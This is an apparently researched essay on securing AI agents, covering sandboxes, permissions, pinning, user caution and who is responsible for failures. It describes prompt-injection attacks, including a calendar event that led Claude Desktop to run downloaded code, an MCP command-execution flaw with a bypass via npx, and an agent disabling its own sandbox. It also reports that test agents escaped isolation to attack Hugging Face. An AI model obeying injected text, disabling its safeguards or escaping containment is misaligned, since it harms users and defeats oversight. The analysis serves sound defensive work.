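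Separate sessions also need separate memories. An agent that reads the malicious email in a session without outside communication might save the instruction as a note and act on it the next day in a session that can send mail. The Frontier Model Forum warns that injected instructions can persist in memory and reappear in later tasks.

The rule counts as structural security only if the harness enforces it, for instance by removing the sending tool once a session has read a stranger's message. If Ruth has to remember what each session is for, the rule still depends on her caution. By default, neither OpenClaw nor the browser agents that Zenity attacked withheld any of the three abilities. Some developers offer a logged-out mode, in which the agent browses without the user's credentials, but the user has to choose it.

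### Verified publishers and pinned releases

Signing and pinning restrict which code or text reaches the agent, while all the controls described so far restrict what that code or text can do after it arrives.

A registry first verifies publishers' identities, for example by making them prove control of a web domain. For each release, the publisher's software computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any file changes, and signs the hash with a secret key. The user's installer recomputes the hash and checks the signature. Pinning records the exact version and hash that somebody has approved, and the installer refuses everything else until somebody changes the record.

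Suppose a thief takes over the account of the honest author who wrote Ruth's receipt skill and publishes an update that copies her password file. If the thief has only the account password, the signature check fails. If the thief also has the signing key, the signature is valid, but the update's hash doesn't match the pinned one, so Ruth's agent keeps the old version. Pinning is the stronger protection here because it doesn't depend on the author keeping anything secret.

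Neither control helps if the release that Ruth pinned was malicious from the start. A signature shows who published the files and that nobody has altered them since, but not that the publisher is honest. A good record doesn't prove honesty either. Security Boulevard's *Widely Used Malicious Extensions Steal ChatGPT, DeepSeek Conversations* (2025) recounts how a group called ShadyPanda published legitimate browser extensions for seven years before sending out malicious updates. Pinning would have blocked those updates, but verifying the publisher would not have.

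Pinning also covers only the files it records, so it can't stop a remote MCP server, or the fake AI assistants that Zargarov described in *AiFrame*, from changing behaviour. It also delays security fixes until somebody has reviewed them.

Chrome accepts extensions from its store only if they carry a valid signature, but it updates them automatically instead of pinning them to one version. The official MCP Registry makes publishers prove that they control the GitHub account or domain in a server's name. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers send users to directories of vetted tools but still let those users add other tools. Li and colleagues report that the large skill marketplaces require no security review before publication. They cite a campaign in July 2026 that reached more than 1.7 million installations and stole keys and cloud credentials.

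The table sets the five mechanisms against the four routes to harm, on the assumption that each is on and correctly configured.

| Mechanism | Malicious extension | Harmful update | Unpatched flaw in the agent | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Limits the damage if the extension runs inside it | Same | Limits the damage, unless the flaw is in the sandbox or acts before it starts | Limits what the agent can read and send |
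| Enforced permissions | Confine the extension to what it declared | Same, if new permissions need fresh consent | Little help if the flaw bypasses the check | Confine each component to its own task |
| CaMeL | No, if the agent trusts the extension's instructions | No | No | Stops injected text from choosing actions, but not false content |
| Rule of Two | Only if the harness counts the extension as untrusted | Same | No | Stops data theft, but not every other harm |
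| Signing and pinning | No | Yes, if the harm is in the pinned files | No; pinning can delay the fix | No |

Only the sandbox offers much protection against an unpatched flaw, and it can't fix the flaw. So even a well-built agent needs updates, though the maker can deliver them automatically.

### Where built-in controls fail

Attackers who adapt their methods have repeatedly got past filters that rely on a model to recognise malicious text. Isolation is a stronger barrier, but it also failed in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing got out and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

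Companies also weaken working controls to make their products more useful. An ordinary web browser treats every page as hostile, so it doesn't let a page run commands, read the user's other files or write its own address in the address bar. According to Help Net Security, the makers of all five coding assistants that Forever tested had relaxed their built-in browsers so that the AI could preview a project or read a page, and in each product one of those three rules no longer held. A protection built into one product can be lost when a company puts that product inside another, and users have no practical way to notice.

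Outdated software can also undo a good design. Trail of Bits found that many AI browsers use versions of Chromium, the open-source program behind Chrome, that are weeks or months behind on security fixes. An attacker who starts with injected text could then use a known browser flaw to escape the page's isolation.

Finally, some frauds don't require the agent to exceed its authority. Suppose a supplier's "revised invoice" contains no hidden instructions but lists a criminal's bank account as the supplier's new one. Ruth asks the assistant to pay it. The assistant stays in its sandbox, uses only the permissions it has and follows her plan exactly, and the money still goes to the criminal. A CaMeL policy could restrict payments to accounts already in the firm's books. But suppliers sometimes change banks, and then somebody at the firm still has to phone the supplier to confirm the new account.

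## Whether caution can replace built-in security

No control on Ruth's laptop can verify whether a supplier has really changed banks, so some caution will always be useful. But people who urge users to be careful can mean three things. They may mean that caution is a substitute for built-in security, so that a developer who warns users well enough can leave the sandbox off. They may mean that it is a complement that catches some of what the controls miss. Or they may mean that it is a temporary measure that users need only until developers finish the controls.

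Refusing to run helper programs would have protected users from nearly all of the malicious skills first found on ClawHub, which is good evidence that caution is a useful addition to built-in security. To replace it, though, caution would have to keep the risk about as low as built-in controls would, for ordinary users, over years of use.

The argument that caution can't do this has four premises:

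1. Some attacks leave a careful user nothing to do.
2. Users often can't see what they would need to judge.
3. Care fails at some rate, and users are exposed again and again.
4. One user's lapse can harm other people.

### Attacks that leave nothing to do

Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, calls the benefit of a precaution "moot" when an attack goes around it. For example, a strong password doesn't help someone whose computer is recording every keystroke. Similarly, on OpenClaw's default settings, an instruction hidden in an email can make the assistant run commands without the user seeing anything they could refuse.

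Ruth could have taken precautions earlier by turning on the sandbox, keeping the assistant away from her mail or never installing it. But the sandbox is built-in security, so turning it on wouldn't show that caution can replace built-in security. The other two precautions would have worked, but she would have lost the help she wanted from the assistant.

Built-in controls also fail against some attacks, but they can stop some that caution can't. In the email case, Ruth's care doesn't help, while a sandbox would stop the command from opening her password file. The premise doesn't establish how common such attacks are, so we can't use it to estimate how much risk a careful user still faces.

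### What users can see

People misjudged security prompts long before agents existed. Felt, Egelman and colleagues, in *How to Ask for Permission*, cite one study in which 95% of participants consented to fake versions of the Windows dialog for approving system changes, and another in which 42% had never noticed Android's permissions. Agents give people more to examine. *Agentic AI Security* (2025) warns that long records of an agent's steps can overwhelm users, and that attackers can trick users into approving unsafe actions.

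Users may not know which decisions they are making. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Claude's chatbot let users set each permission to "Always allow", "Blocked" or "Needs approval". Under "Needs approval", it created an email draft without asking, and said afterwards that it had inferred permission from the user's request. Someone who chose that setting would reasonably have expected to see every such action. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, the researchers found no way within the app to withdraw a folder permission from an old session. They could only observe these products from outside, and the companies may have changed them since.

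Wang and colleagues reply that bad prompts should be improved. They point to browser warnings about faulty security certificates, which most users ignored in the 2000s. After researchers simplified the wording, reduced the number of warnings and made the safe choice automatic, people heeded the warnings much more often.

This is the best reply to the second premise, and the experiments on approval prompts support it. But two of those three changes took decisions away from the user. The approval screen that more than halved unsafe approvals also relied on software that tracked where each file came from. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) goes further with a design called Prudentia, which uses fixed rules about where data may flow to determine when to ask the user, so an attacker can't persuade the agent not to ask. This kind of help lets users judge better, but it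 is itself a form of built-in security.

### How small failure rates add up

Suppose a share m of the extensions a user considers is malicious, and vetting catches a share c of those. The chance that any one choice lets malware through is m(1 − c). Over n independent choices, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − m(1 − c))^n.

The table uses 20 choices and roughly the lowest and highest published shares of malicious skills.

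| Share of malicious skills the user catches | Chance of at least one getting through if 0.16% are malicious | Chance if 12% are malicious |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2% | 92% |
| 80% | 0.6% | 38% |
| 95% | 0.2% | 11% |

These inputs are illustrative. Nobody has measured c for ordinary users, 80% may be too high, and neither value of m is the chance that a skill Ruth picks will be harmful.

A single user might reasonably accept a risk of 0.6%, but a developer who leaves the sandbox off accepts it for every user. Among a million users who each made 20 choices, about 6,400 would have a malicious skill on their machines despite following the advice. Vetting would still be well worth recommending, because it would have spared about 25,000 others.

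The formula assumes that everyone is equally careful, which is unrealistic. Suppose half of users catch every malicious skill and the other half catch 60%, so the average is still 80%. If 12% of skills are malicious, the overall chance falls from 38% to about 31%. But the less careful half bear all of that risk, and each of them faces a chance of about 63%. Attackers also adapt to whatever users have learned to check, which would push c down over time.

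A more serious objection is that the same arithmetic applies to built-in controls that rely on judgement. An imperfect malware scanner will eventually miss something, and so will a model that reviews an agent's actions, which is a good reason not to rely on either alone. The risk doesn't build up with a file permission, because it produces the same result every time. And when a developer corrects a scanner's mistake, every user gets the correction, whereas each user has to learn from their own mistakes.

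Caution works much better in this calculation when it supplements built-in security than when it replaces it. Suppose Ruth catches 80% of malicious skills and a sandbox prevents serious harm from nine in ten of those she misses. With 12% of skills malicious, her chance of serious harm over 20 choices falls from 38% to about 5%. If the sandbox made her feel so safe that she stopped vetting, her chance of serious harm would be about 21%. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the field, similarly recommends combining several defences that work at different stages rather than relying on any one.

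### Harm to other people

If a skill steals the password to Ruth's mail, the thief can send a fake revised invoice from her address to customers who have good reason to trust it. Those customers can't vet her skills or install her updates. An extension author who loses control of their account can expose far more people, since a harmful update may reach everyone who installed the extension.

If enough people were careful, attacks might become unprofitable and criminals might give up, which would protect careless users too. This may work against attacks that cost a lot to mount, but many cost almost nothing, so criminals can continue even when nearly everyone ignores them. Herley cites a spam campaign in which criminals sent 350 million messages to make $2,731 in sales.

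Another reply is to make careless users bear more of the losses. That might make them more careful, but if 12% of skills were malicious, a user would have to catch about 99.6% of those to keep the risk of choosing one below 1% over 20 choices.

Sometimes the user is the attacker, and asking that user to be careful protects nobody. Michael and Roesner give the example of a customer service agent, which serves many people and can't let any one of them set its permissions, because that person might use it to act against the others.

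This premise doesn't mean that central control is always safer. A flaw in a widely used sandbox or a bad automatic update can harm all its users at once. That risk is a reason to build the controls well and to use more than one, and careful users can't make up for a flaw they have no way of noticing.

### Whether care is worth the effort

Even if careful users could keep themselves safe, they might have good reason not to try. Herley argued that people who ignore security advice are often behaving rationally, because the effort of following it outweighs the harm from the attacks. Everyone who follows the advice spends time on it every day, but it benefits only the few who would otherwise have become victims.

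Suppose an attack does harm H to each victim, and a precaution reduces a user's yearly chance of becoming one by Δp. The precaution is worthwhile only if its cost in effort is less than the harm it prevents on average:

ΔCost < Δp · H.

In Herley's example, an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim loses ten hours. Advice that prevented the attack completely would save users time overall only if following it took less than 0.98 seconds a day. Real advice took far more time than it could save. Herley estimated that phishing caught 0.37% of users a year, so at ten hours per victim, the average user lost 2.22 minutes a year. Inspecting web addresses for a minute a day would take 365 minutes a year, or 164 times as long.

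Including the money lost to phishing didn't change the result much. Herley put phishing losses in the United States at $60 million a year, or 33 cents for each adult online, and banks refunded most of that. This part of the argument doesn't apply well to agents, because no bank can restore a customer's privacy or a deleted folder, and a small firm may not get its money back.

For Ruth, the answer depends heavily on which precaution she takes. At the pace of the researchers who labelled skills by hand, about a dozen a day, reading 20 skills would take her around 13 hours. Suppose she caught 80% of the malicious ones. If 12% of skills were malicious, the reading would save her time overall if she would lose more than about 25 hours to an infection. If 0.16% were malicious, she would have to lose more than about 530 hours. She doesn't know which percentage is closer to the truth, so she can't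 tell whether the reading is worthwhile.

Refusing any skill that tells her to install another program takes much less time. If this took a minute per skill and caught only half of the malicious ones, it would save her time overall at the low share of malicious skills, provided an infection would take up more than about 21 hours. Herley's argument is therefore strong against asking everyone to audit code, but very weak against a few quick rules. Herley also says that much security advice is beneficial and that the paper isn't meant to encourage people to ignore it.

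Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson (2018), in *Dancing Pigs or Externalities?*, tested how well people make this trade-off. They invited 150 online workers to use a simulated bank account holding up to $5 of real money. They told each participant that the chance of a simulated hack was 1%, 20% or 50%, and offered two-factor authentication, an extra login code that reduced the risk by a stated amount. More than half made the financially better choice, and people facing higher risks did so more often.

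At the lowest risk, the extra code was never worth the time, so the participants who chose badly there were too careful. This complicates Herley's account, in which users correctly ignore advice about rare threats. The participants also knew the exact odds, which no agent user does. They tended to stick with their first decision when they played again, so a habit of approving everything may be hard to break.

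The researchers estimated what would happen if Amazon's marketplace for online work offered the same protection. Requiring everyone to use it would lose about $126 a week for every 1,000 workers, while limiting it to those who benefit would gain $96. The researchers chose several of the inputs arbitrarily, so the amounts matter less than the change from loss to gain. Advice works better when it goes to the people most at risk, such as Ruth, whose assistant reads strangers' mail and can access the firm's accounts.

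With built-in security, a developer can do the work once for everybody. One minute from each of a million users adds up to about 16,700 hours, or more than eight years of full-time work. If a developer could make that minute unnecessary with less work, people would save time overall. Built-in controls still have to pass Herley's test, because a sandbox that keeps blocking legitimate work also takes up users' time.

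Schneier's *Security Design* blames systems that demand counterintuitive behaviour from users, and Herley's numbers mostly support this view. But neither argument shows that software can make every decision for users.

### What only the user knows

Wang and colleagues make the strongest case for keeping people involved. They argue that security requires human judgement because the same action may be helpful or harmful depending on the user's intent, which only the user really knows.

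They give five reasons. The first is that people's requests are imprecise, so a model that checks an agent's actions against the request has an unreliable standard. For example, someone who says "read the file and follow its instructions" has authorised whatever an attacker wrote in the file. The second is that some of the information needed to judge an action isn't in the request, so even a perfect model couldn't recover it. The third is that using one model to guard another is circular.

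The fourth reason is that people can state a limit more reliably than a model can infer one. If the user allows the agent to read only the project folder, software can check each request against that rule without guesswork. A model that has to decide whether another file is relevant to fixing a bug must infer the user's circumstances. The last reason is current industry practice. In April 2026, 15 of the 21 deployed systems in the sample asked for approval while the agent worked, and 14 let users write policies. None automatically checked actions against the user's original request in the way that several academic papers propose.

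They don't think better models would solve the problem. A more capable model will make fewer mistakes, but it still can't know a preference the user never expressed. They cite an experiment in which letting agents ask for clarification improved task success by up to 74%. The experiment measured performance, not safety, but it suggests that the missing information matters.

The argument from intent is convincing, but the argument from industry practice is weaker. Companies may use approval prompts because they are easy to build, and the number of products that have them doesn't show how many attacks they stop. The count is also out of date. Since August, Claude Code has let a model answer most permission requests by default, and Michael and Roesner found model reviewers in other commercial agents too.

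None of this defends caution as a substitute for built-in security. Wang and colleagues call the current forms of human participation "broken". They count a boundary that a user sets as human participation, even when the software enforces it. A folder limit that Ruth has set still holds if she later approves the wrong command, so it is built-in security. Wang and colleagues mainly oppose letting a model determine the user's intent, a position compatible with strict limits on what the agent can do.

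Adding a person doesn't necessarily fix what the software does badly, either. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price describe the assumption that it does as a trap policymakers fall into when they worry about what algorithms can't do. Ruth knows what she intends, but that protects her only if the software shows her the action in time.

The argument therefore supports letting users make choices within limits that the software enforces. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes one way to do this, in which software first blocks actions on a forbidden list, then allows actions on a low-risk list, and asks the user about everything else. The software sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether they can be undone. Ruth's assistant, for example, could be blocked from reading saved passwords, allowed to file invoices, and required to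 ask before paying a new account.

### How temporary the need for caution is

Software can make a decision for users if nearly all of them would want the same answer and the software has the information to give it. Nobody wants a receipt skill to read their saved passwords, so there is no reason to ask each user. Preferences differ more over a rule that Michael and Roesner imagine, which lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines. It would suit many people, but not someone who books through a specialist travel service or never wants to share passport details.

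| Decision | What software could take over | What would remain with the user |
|---|---|---|
| Installing a security fix for the agent | Nearly all of it, through automatic updates | Very little |
| Checking whether an approved skill has changed | Comparing its files with the pinned version | Accepting a new version, or choosing someone to review it |
| Judging whether a new skill is malicious | Some of it, with a sandbox to limit the damage from mistakes | Deciding whether the skill is worth having |
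| Choosing what data a task may use | Sensible defaults | Exceptions that depend on the user's preferences |
| Sending an unusual message or payment | Blocking what the user has ruled out | Saying whether this one is intended |
| Confirming a supplier's new bank account | Stopping the payment until somebody confirms it | Contacting the supplier and judging the answer |

The "temporary" label therefore fits updating best. It also fits much of vetting, since Ruth would have less need to read scripts if a malicious one could do little damage. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) predicts that human review will become a bottleneck as agents produce more changes, and that this will push organisations towards controls that don't require a person to check each one.

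Approval is harder to replace, although the number of prompts could fall a lot. *How To Ask For Permission* gives guidelines for matching each smartphone permission to the most suitable way of granting it, and a preliminary evaluation suggested that users would see fewer warnings. Software can also learn some preferences, and Wang and colleagues cite a system that predicted users' approval decisions with 85.1% accuracy. It could help draft a policy for Ruth to correct, but it would get about 15 in every 100 decisions wrong, and some of those might be payments.

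Edwards, Poole and Stoll, in *Security Automation Considered Harmful?*, warn against taking security decisions away from users merely because people see them as the weakest link. Cranor, in *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop*, advises designers to keep people out of security tasks where feasible and to support them properly where it isn't. Under this advice, Ruth's assistant would stop a payment to a new account and show her the old and new details side by side. An agent might one day phone the supplier for her, but she would still have to decide how much money to risk on the answer.

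Caution is also temporary only if developers replace it with built-in controls, and they may not use a control even after it has been invented. Wang and colleagues describe a research system that asks for approval only when an action looks risky. In controlled experiments, it stopped every targeted attack and reduced the agent's usefulness by 2%, yet none of the 21 products they examined had adopted it. OpenClaw already has a sandbox, but it is off by default, so Ruth has to be more careful than she would if it were on.

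## Who should be responsible: developers, platforms or users

OpenClaw's maintainers built a sandbox but left it off by default, and a user named Ruth never turned it on. If a hidden instruction in an email then makes her assistant send out her saved passwords, people will disagree about who was responsible, partly because "responsible" can mean causing the harm, being able to prevent it, or being liable for it.

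The thief who wrote the email caused the theft and deserves most of the blame. But such thieves are hard to find, so people soon start arguing about the responsibility of those who could have prevented the theft. Ruth could have changed one setting, and the maintainers could have changed it for every user at once. But being able to prevent a loss doesn't determine who is liable, meaning who has to pay for it or answer for it in court. A neighbour who noticed that Ruth's office door was open could have prevented a burglary, yet usually owes her nothing. An employer may have to pay for an employee's mistake even if it had no practical way to prevent it.

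When researchers report a weakness, the company often accepts their account of what happened but denies responsibility for preventing it. This happened in two disputes in 2026 over MCP servers that run on the user's own computer.

### The calendar entry

Extensions for Claude Desktop, Anthropic's assistant program for personal computers, are local MCP servers that Anthropic distributes through its own marketplace. Users install them with one click, much like browser add-ons. In February 2026, the browser-security firm LayerX pointed out in *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* that browser add-ons run inside the browser's restrictions, while these extensions had no sandbox and could read any file or run any command that the user could.

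LayerX's researchers used a Google Calendar connector and an extension that can run commands. They created a calendar event called "Task Management", with instructions in the description to download and run some code. Then they asked Claude to check the latest events and "take care of it for me". Claude read the event, passed the instructions to the other extension and ran the code. According to LayerX, no confirmation prompt appeared. The firm rated the flaw 10 out of 10 on the standard severity scale and said it affected more than 10,000 users and 50 extensions. Underhill (2026) noted in *10K Claude Desktop Users Exposed by Zero-Click Vulnerability* that there was no public evidence of real attacks.

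LayerX argued that calendar text should never reach a program that runs commands unless the user has knowingly agreed to it at least once. Its researcher Roy Paz said he had also tested Microsoft's Copilot, OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet. He says in CSO Online's *Anthropic’s DXT poses “critical RCE vulnerability” by running with full system privileges* (2026) that those products ask for permission before going beyond the user's explicit instruction.

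Anthropic didn't dispute most of this. It told LayerX that the flaw "falls outside our current threat model", the set of attacks it designs the product to withstand (Infosecurity Magazine, *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*). Anthropic described the MCP feature as a tool for local development, in which users choose the servers and set their permissions. The attack worked only on someone who had intentionally installed both tools and "granted permission to run them without prompts". Anthropic spokesperson Jennifer Martinez told CSO Online that "the security boundary is defined by the user's configuration choices" and by the computer's existing security controls. She recommended the same caution as with any other third-party software, and said that Anthropic and the rest of the industry were working on prompt injection.

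The point about prompts weakens LayerX's account. The attack may have been silent because the user had earlier chosen not to see prompts, in which case it's misleading to say that she never consented. But she would have consented only to Claude running commands for her own tasks, not commands that a stranger had put in her calendar. A permission that applies to a whole tool can't allow one without allowing the other.

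The comparison with ordinary software is less convincing. Someone who installs a calendar and a command-line program doesn't expect a calendar appointment to start the command-line program. Both extensions in LayerX's test could have been free of malicious code, so a user who vetted each one carefully would have found nothing wrong. The danger came from the way Anthropic designed Claude to combine them. One-click installation from a marketplace also suggests an audience beyond software developers.

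Outside experts divided the blame differently. Roy Ben Alta, who runs an AI company and used to work at Meta, told CSO Online that combining actions is the whole purpose of an agent, so businesses should control which extensions their staff use. He also thought Anthropic should improve its permission boundaries. Rock Lambros, who runs a security company, replied that Anthropic had already built a sandbox for Claude Code but released the desktop extensions without one. His reply is strong because it shows that Anthropic knew how to build the missing control.

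Building an agent into a browser does not always keep it away from the user's files. LayerX's Eyal Arazi argued that rivals avoided the problem this way because browsers are separated from those files, but Zenity's attack on Comet in August reached local files through a browser.

Anthropic hadn't changed the design when LayerX published its findings, and Paz expected a proper fix to require a full redesign and take weeks. It's unclear whether Anthropic has since separated the extensions from one another. Anthropic plans to make auto mode the default in most of its other apps. This could help if it covers these extensions, because a second model would review a command like LayerX's before it ran.

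### The command that starts a server

The other dispute was about the code that starts local servers. An application has to launch a local MCP server before using it. The official toolkits for building MCP software do this with a setting that holds a command and its arguments, such as `python` and `myapp.py`. The toolkit runs the command, then exchanges messages with the new program through its standard input and output (stdio).

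In April 2026 OX Security, a company that sells software-security tools, objected that the toolkits run any command the setting contains. If the command doesn't start an MCP server, the toolkit returns an error, but only after running the command. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* describes the setting as safe if the application's developer has written the command in advance. If the application takes the command from a web form, anyone who can reach the form can run commands on the machine running the application.

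OX found this mistake in many applications. LangFlow, an open-source project owned by IBM, let people add a server without logging in, and 915 copies were reachable from the internet. In the code editor Windsurf, the agent could edit the file that lists the user's MCP servers, so hidden text on a web page could make it add an entry whose command ran immediately.

OX Security ran commands on six live services and reported problems to more than 30 projects and companies. Its *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* also gives much larger numbers, which deserve some caution. The download figure isn't a count of users, since one developer may download a package hundreds of times, and the 200,000 servers are an upper estimate. OX found a little over 7,000 publicly accessible servers.

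OX asked Anthropic to change the toolkits. According to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post that also promotes its author's own security product, OX proposed four fixes:

- Run only commands declared in a manifest.
- Block high-risk programs by default.
- Make developers set a "dangerous mode" flag before using a command that can vary.
- Have marketplaces require manifests signed by verified developers.

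OX argued that a single change to the official toolkits would protect every project built on them.

Anthropic declined, replying that running the command is "an explicit part of how stdio MCP servers work" and that the design is "a secure default", as quoted by flyingpenguin. OX says Anthropic also considered it the developer's job to check the input. LangChain, whose own toolkit passes the same setting along, replied that application authors must validate anything from an untrusted source. LangChain's current *Security policy* tells developers to limit permissions, consider sandboxing, and assume that a model may use its access in any way the permissions allow. Cursor answered that users have to accept any edit to its server list. OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* also names Amazon, NVIDIA and GitHub Copilot among those that treated the behaviour as expected.

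These replies have a reasonable technical basis. Penligent, another security vendor, notes that a local application has to start something to talk to a local server. Model Context Protocol's security policy adds that a malicious server can already run any code once someone has started it, so checking later messages would come too late. The policy states that stdio "is not a sandbox" and leaves isolation to whoever runs servers with reduced privileges.

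Also, only the application can track where a command came from, because text typed by a stranger and text written by the developer look the same by the time they reach LangChain's code. Similarly, database libraries will run a destructive query if an application supplies one, and people normally blame the application. But those libraries also offer parameterised queries, which make the safe method easy to use. OX says the MCP toolkits did not warn developers that this setting was dangerous. It suggested, among other things, letting users choose only from commands the developer had fixed in advance.

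The application builder Flowise checked its input by allowing only certain programs and removing special characters, but OX got past this in one step. One of the allowed programs was npx, which normally downloads and starts a package but has an option that makes it run any command. OX treats this as evidence that checks by individual applications won't work. The bypass also counts against OX's proposal to block risky programs, because blocking npx would stop the many MCP servers that start through it. Letting users choose only from complete, fixed commands would be much safer, though they could add only the servers offered.

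OX's claim that a change would protect everyone "instantly" is also too optimistic, because projects would have to adopt the new toolkit and their users would then have to update. Very few of the Ollama servers in the earlier study were updated.

After OX's first report, Anthropic added advice to its documentation to use stdio adapters "with caution", according to flyingpenguin. The basic design has stayed the same. In August 2026 the security company Cantina still warned that anyone who can influence the launch settings has a way to run programs on the machine. The design may yet change, since Model Context Protocol's security group lists the isolation of stdio processes among the topics it shares with the transports group. Some applications, including LiteLLM and DocsGPT, have fixed their own versions of the problem, while Upsonic only added a warning.

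Anthropic made the original choice, but it may no longer be able to change the protocol alone because other organisations now share the power to revise it. *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* reports that Anthropic donated MCP to the Linux Foundation in December 2025. OX first contacted Anthropic afterwards, on 7 January 2026.

### What each party can do

Developers are in the best position to know how their software can fail, because they wrote it, receive the reports of flaws, and can compare hundreds of incidents while a user sees only one. They also choose the default settings, which determine how safe most people are because few people change them.

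Their other advantage is scale. Suppose n applications depend on a toolkit. Each could fix a problem separately at a cost of d hours, or the toolkit's makers could fix it once for F hours, after which each application would need a hours to adapt. The central fix takes less work overall if

F + n·a < n·d.

OX says the problem reaches more than 200 open-source projects. If fixing each project separately took 40 hours and adapting it to a central fix took 10, the central fix would save work overall as long as it took less than 6,000 hours to make, or about three years of one person's work. These hours are invented, but adapting a project would have to take almost as long as fixing it separately for the central fix to require more work. MCP's maintainers accept part of this reasoning. In their policy, they write that many flaws come from patterns shared across the official toolkits, and they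 ask maintainers to coordinate so that fixes can come out together.

Developers also influence what other people can prevent. Anthropic says that the user's choices define the security boundary, which is true of Claude Desktop partly because Anthropic left out the sandbox that would have provided another boundary. A company can't escape a duty just by designing its product so that only the customer can perform it.

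Platforms such as ClawHub and the Chrome Web Store can see what all their publishers upload. They can find out that the account behind one fake updater has uploaded 27 others, which a user looking at a single listing can't know. They can also remove a listing for everyone and may be able to warn people who have already installed it. But platforms gain money or popularity from having many listings, which gives them a reason to accept too many. OX submitted a harmless test version of a malicious server to 11 MCP registries, and nine accepted it.

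However, a platform can't easily judge behaviour that depends on a remote server, and a strict platform will reject some legitimate software. The official MCP Registry doesn't host the code it lists. It would be unreasonable to expect a catalogue of links to inspect software as closely as a store that hosts and recommends it.

Users and their employers choose which accounts to connect, and only they know whether a laptop holds holiday photos or payroll records. Some of them also want the power that a safe default would remove. A programmer may install an extension because it can run commands, and LayerX's advice to keep MCP connectors off any system "where security matters" would not help him. The Frontier Model Forum points out that users differ in skill and in willingness to take risks, and that the possible damage grows with the permissions a user grants.

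Employers can use this knowledge to protect a whole office. Underhill advises them to remove powerful extensions from computers that take in outside email or calendar entries, and to block programs they haven't approved. But choosing to take a risk makes someone responsible for it only if they had a fair chance to understand it. The calendar user would have had to see that two permissions that looked safe could together let a stranger run code.

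### OpenClaw's position

OpenClaw's maintainers are unusually explicit about which security problems they consider theirs. Their *Security trust model* assumes that each installation serves one person, or a team whose members trust each other. It describes running commands without approval as "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself". If someone reports that hidden instructions manipulated the model, the maintainers close the report without action unless the attack also bypassed a policy, a login or a sandbox.

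They do accept reports that meet this standard. OSV's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* describes a rule that was supposed to stop the model from changing sensitive settings. The maintainers updated the list of protected settings by hand, and it became incomplete as the program grew, so a manipulated model could save unsafe settings. This counted as a flaw because OpenClaw had set a limit and the model could cross it.

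This policy is a sensible way for a small team to sort many reports, and people who read it know what counts as a flaw. But oddly, the fewer protections OpenClaw turns on, the fewer attacks count as flaws. If an email tricks Ruth's assistant into sending away her passwords while the sandbox is off, the maintainers could close her report because the attack had no sandbox to escape. If the sandbox had been on and the same email had got past it, they would have had a flaw to fix.

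The policy also fits poorly with some of OpenClaw's own advice. In its overview, OpenClaw tells people who keep the defaults that they "are in good shape". In its trust model, it tells them to assume that the AI model can be manipulated and to limit the damage when that happens. On a default installation, a manipulated model can run any command that Ruth can. OpenClaw can reasonably ask her to turn on the sandbox if she needs one, but it shouldn't tell her that she is fine without it.

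### The cheapest way to prevent harm

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed that the party who could have avoided a harm most cheaply should bear its cost, rather than the party who caused it. This party is often called the least-cost avoider. The cost of avoidance includes money, time and any usefulness lost. If avoiding the harm would cost every party more than the harm itself, nobody should have to prevent it, although someone still has to bear the loss.

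A hobbyist who turns off a sandbox because it blocks an experiment with his home heating knows what he has done and can turn it back on in seconds. The developer could stop him only by removing the option for everyone, including people with a good reason to use it. The hobbyist is therefore the one who can most easily prevent harm, and if a thief then uses the hobbyist's account to defraud his friends, the hobbyist bears some responsibility for that too.

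This answer depends on how the switch works. If the agent can turn the sandbox off by itself, as Cursor's agent did in Forever's test, the developer could prevent that more easily than the hobbyist could watch for it. The developer is also better placed to act if the sandbox blocks so much ordinary work that nearly everyone disables it, because repairing the sandbox would do more good than warning people to leave it on.

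When a company laptop comes with an agent already installed, the employer is better placed than the office worker using it to decide what the agent can access. She didn't choose the agent and may not be allowed to change its settings. Even if employees could change them, 200 people spending five minutes each would take about 17 hours in total, and some would forget. An administrator could apply one setting to every laptop in perhaps an hour. The employer also knows which files her job requires.

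The developer still has the easier task of making the initial setting safe and letting administrators lock it. How much a safe default helps depends largely on the employer's size. A bank has people who can configure an agent properly, while Ruth's plumbing firm has only Ruth, who is both the user and, in effect, the administrator. She would therefore benefit far more than the bank.

The last case is a registry that puts a malicious skill on its front page. The skill's author is guilty, but may be anonymous and abroad. The registry could inspect the skill once instead of leaving every visitor to inspect it separately. If it features 50 skills, a specialist who reads a dozen a day could check them all in about four days, but reading every skill on the registry would take years.

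The registry should have a much stricter duty for skills it recommends than for skills it merely hosts, because a recommendation makes people less careful and so contributes to the harm. For the thousands of other listings, automatic scanning and quick removal are more realistic. If the agent's developer could have contained the skill with a sandbox, the developer still had a duty to do so, even if the registry also failed. The two precautions catch different mistakes, and both may be worth their cost.

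The least-cost avoider principle is harder to apply where nobody knows the costs. Anthropic and OX disagree about whether changing the toolkits would prevent many attacks or mostly inconvenience developers, and the principle doesn't resolve that. Costs also change. Once someone has published a good sandbox, other developers can no longer say that they would have to invent one.

### Duties on unpaid authors

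The usual objection to giving developers more responsibility is that much of this software comes from people who give it away. An early version of OpenClaw's security policy called the project "a labor of love" and said there was no budget to pay people who report flaws. If volunteers had to compensate every user who suffered a theft, their safest choice would be to stop publishing. People who used the software safely would then lose it, and large companies with lawyers would face less competition.

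This is a good argument against making volunteers pay for every loss, but a much weaker one against asking them to take simple precautions. Turning on a finished sandbox by default is a far smaller burden than compensating victims, although the maintainers would probably have to help users whose tasks stopped working. Handling reports takes more work. At nearly six security advisories a day, OpenClaw's workload could exhaust a volunteer team even if nobody sued it.

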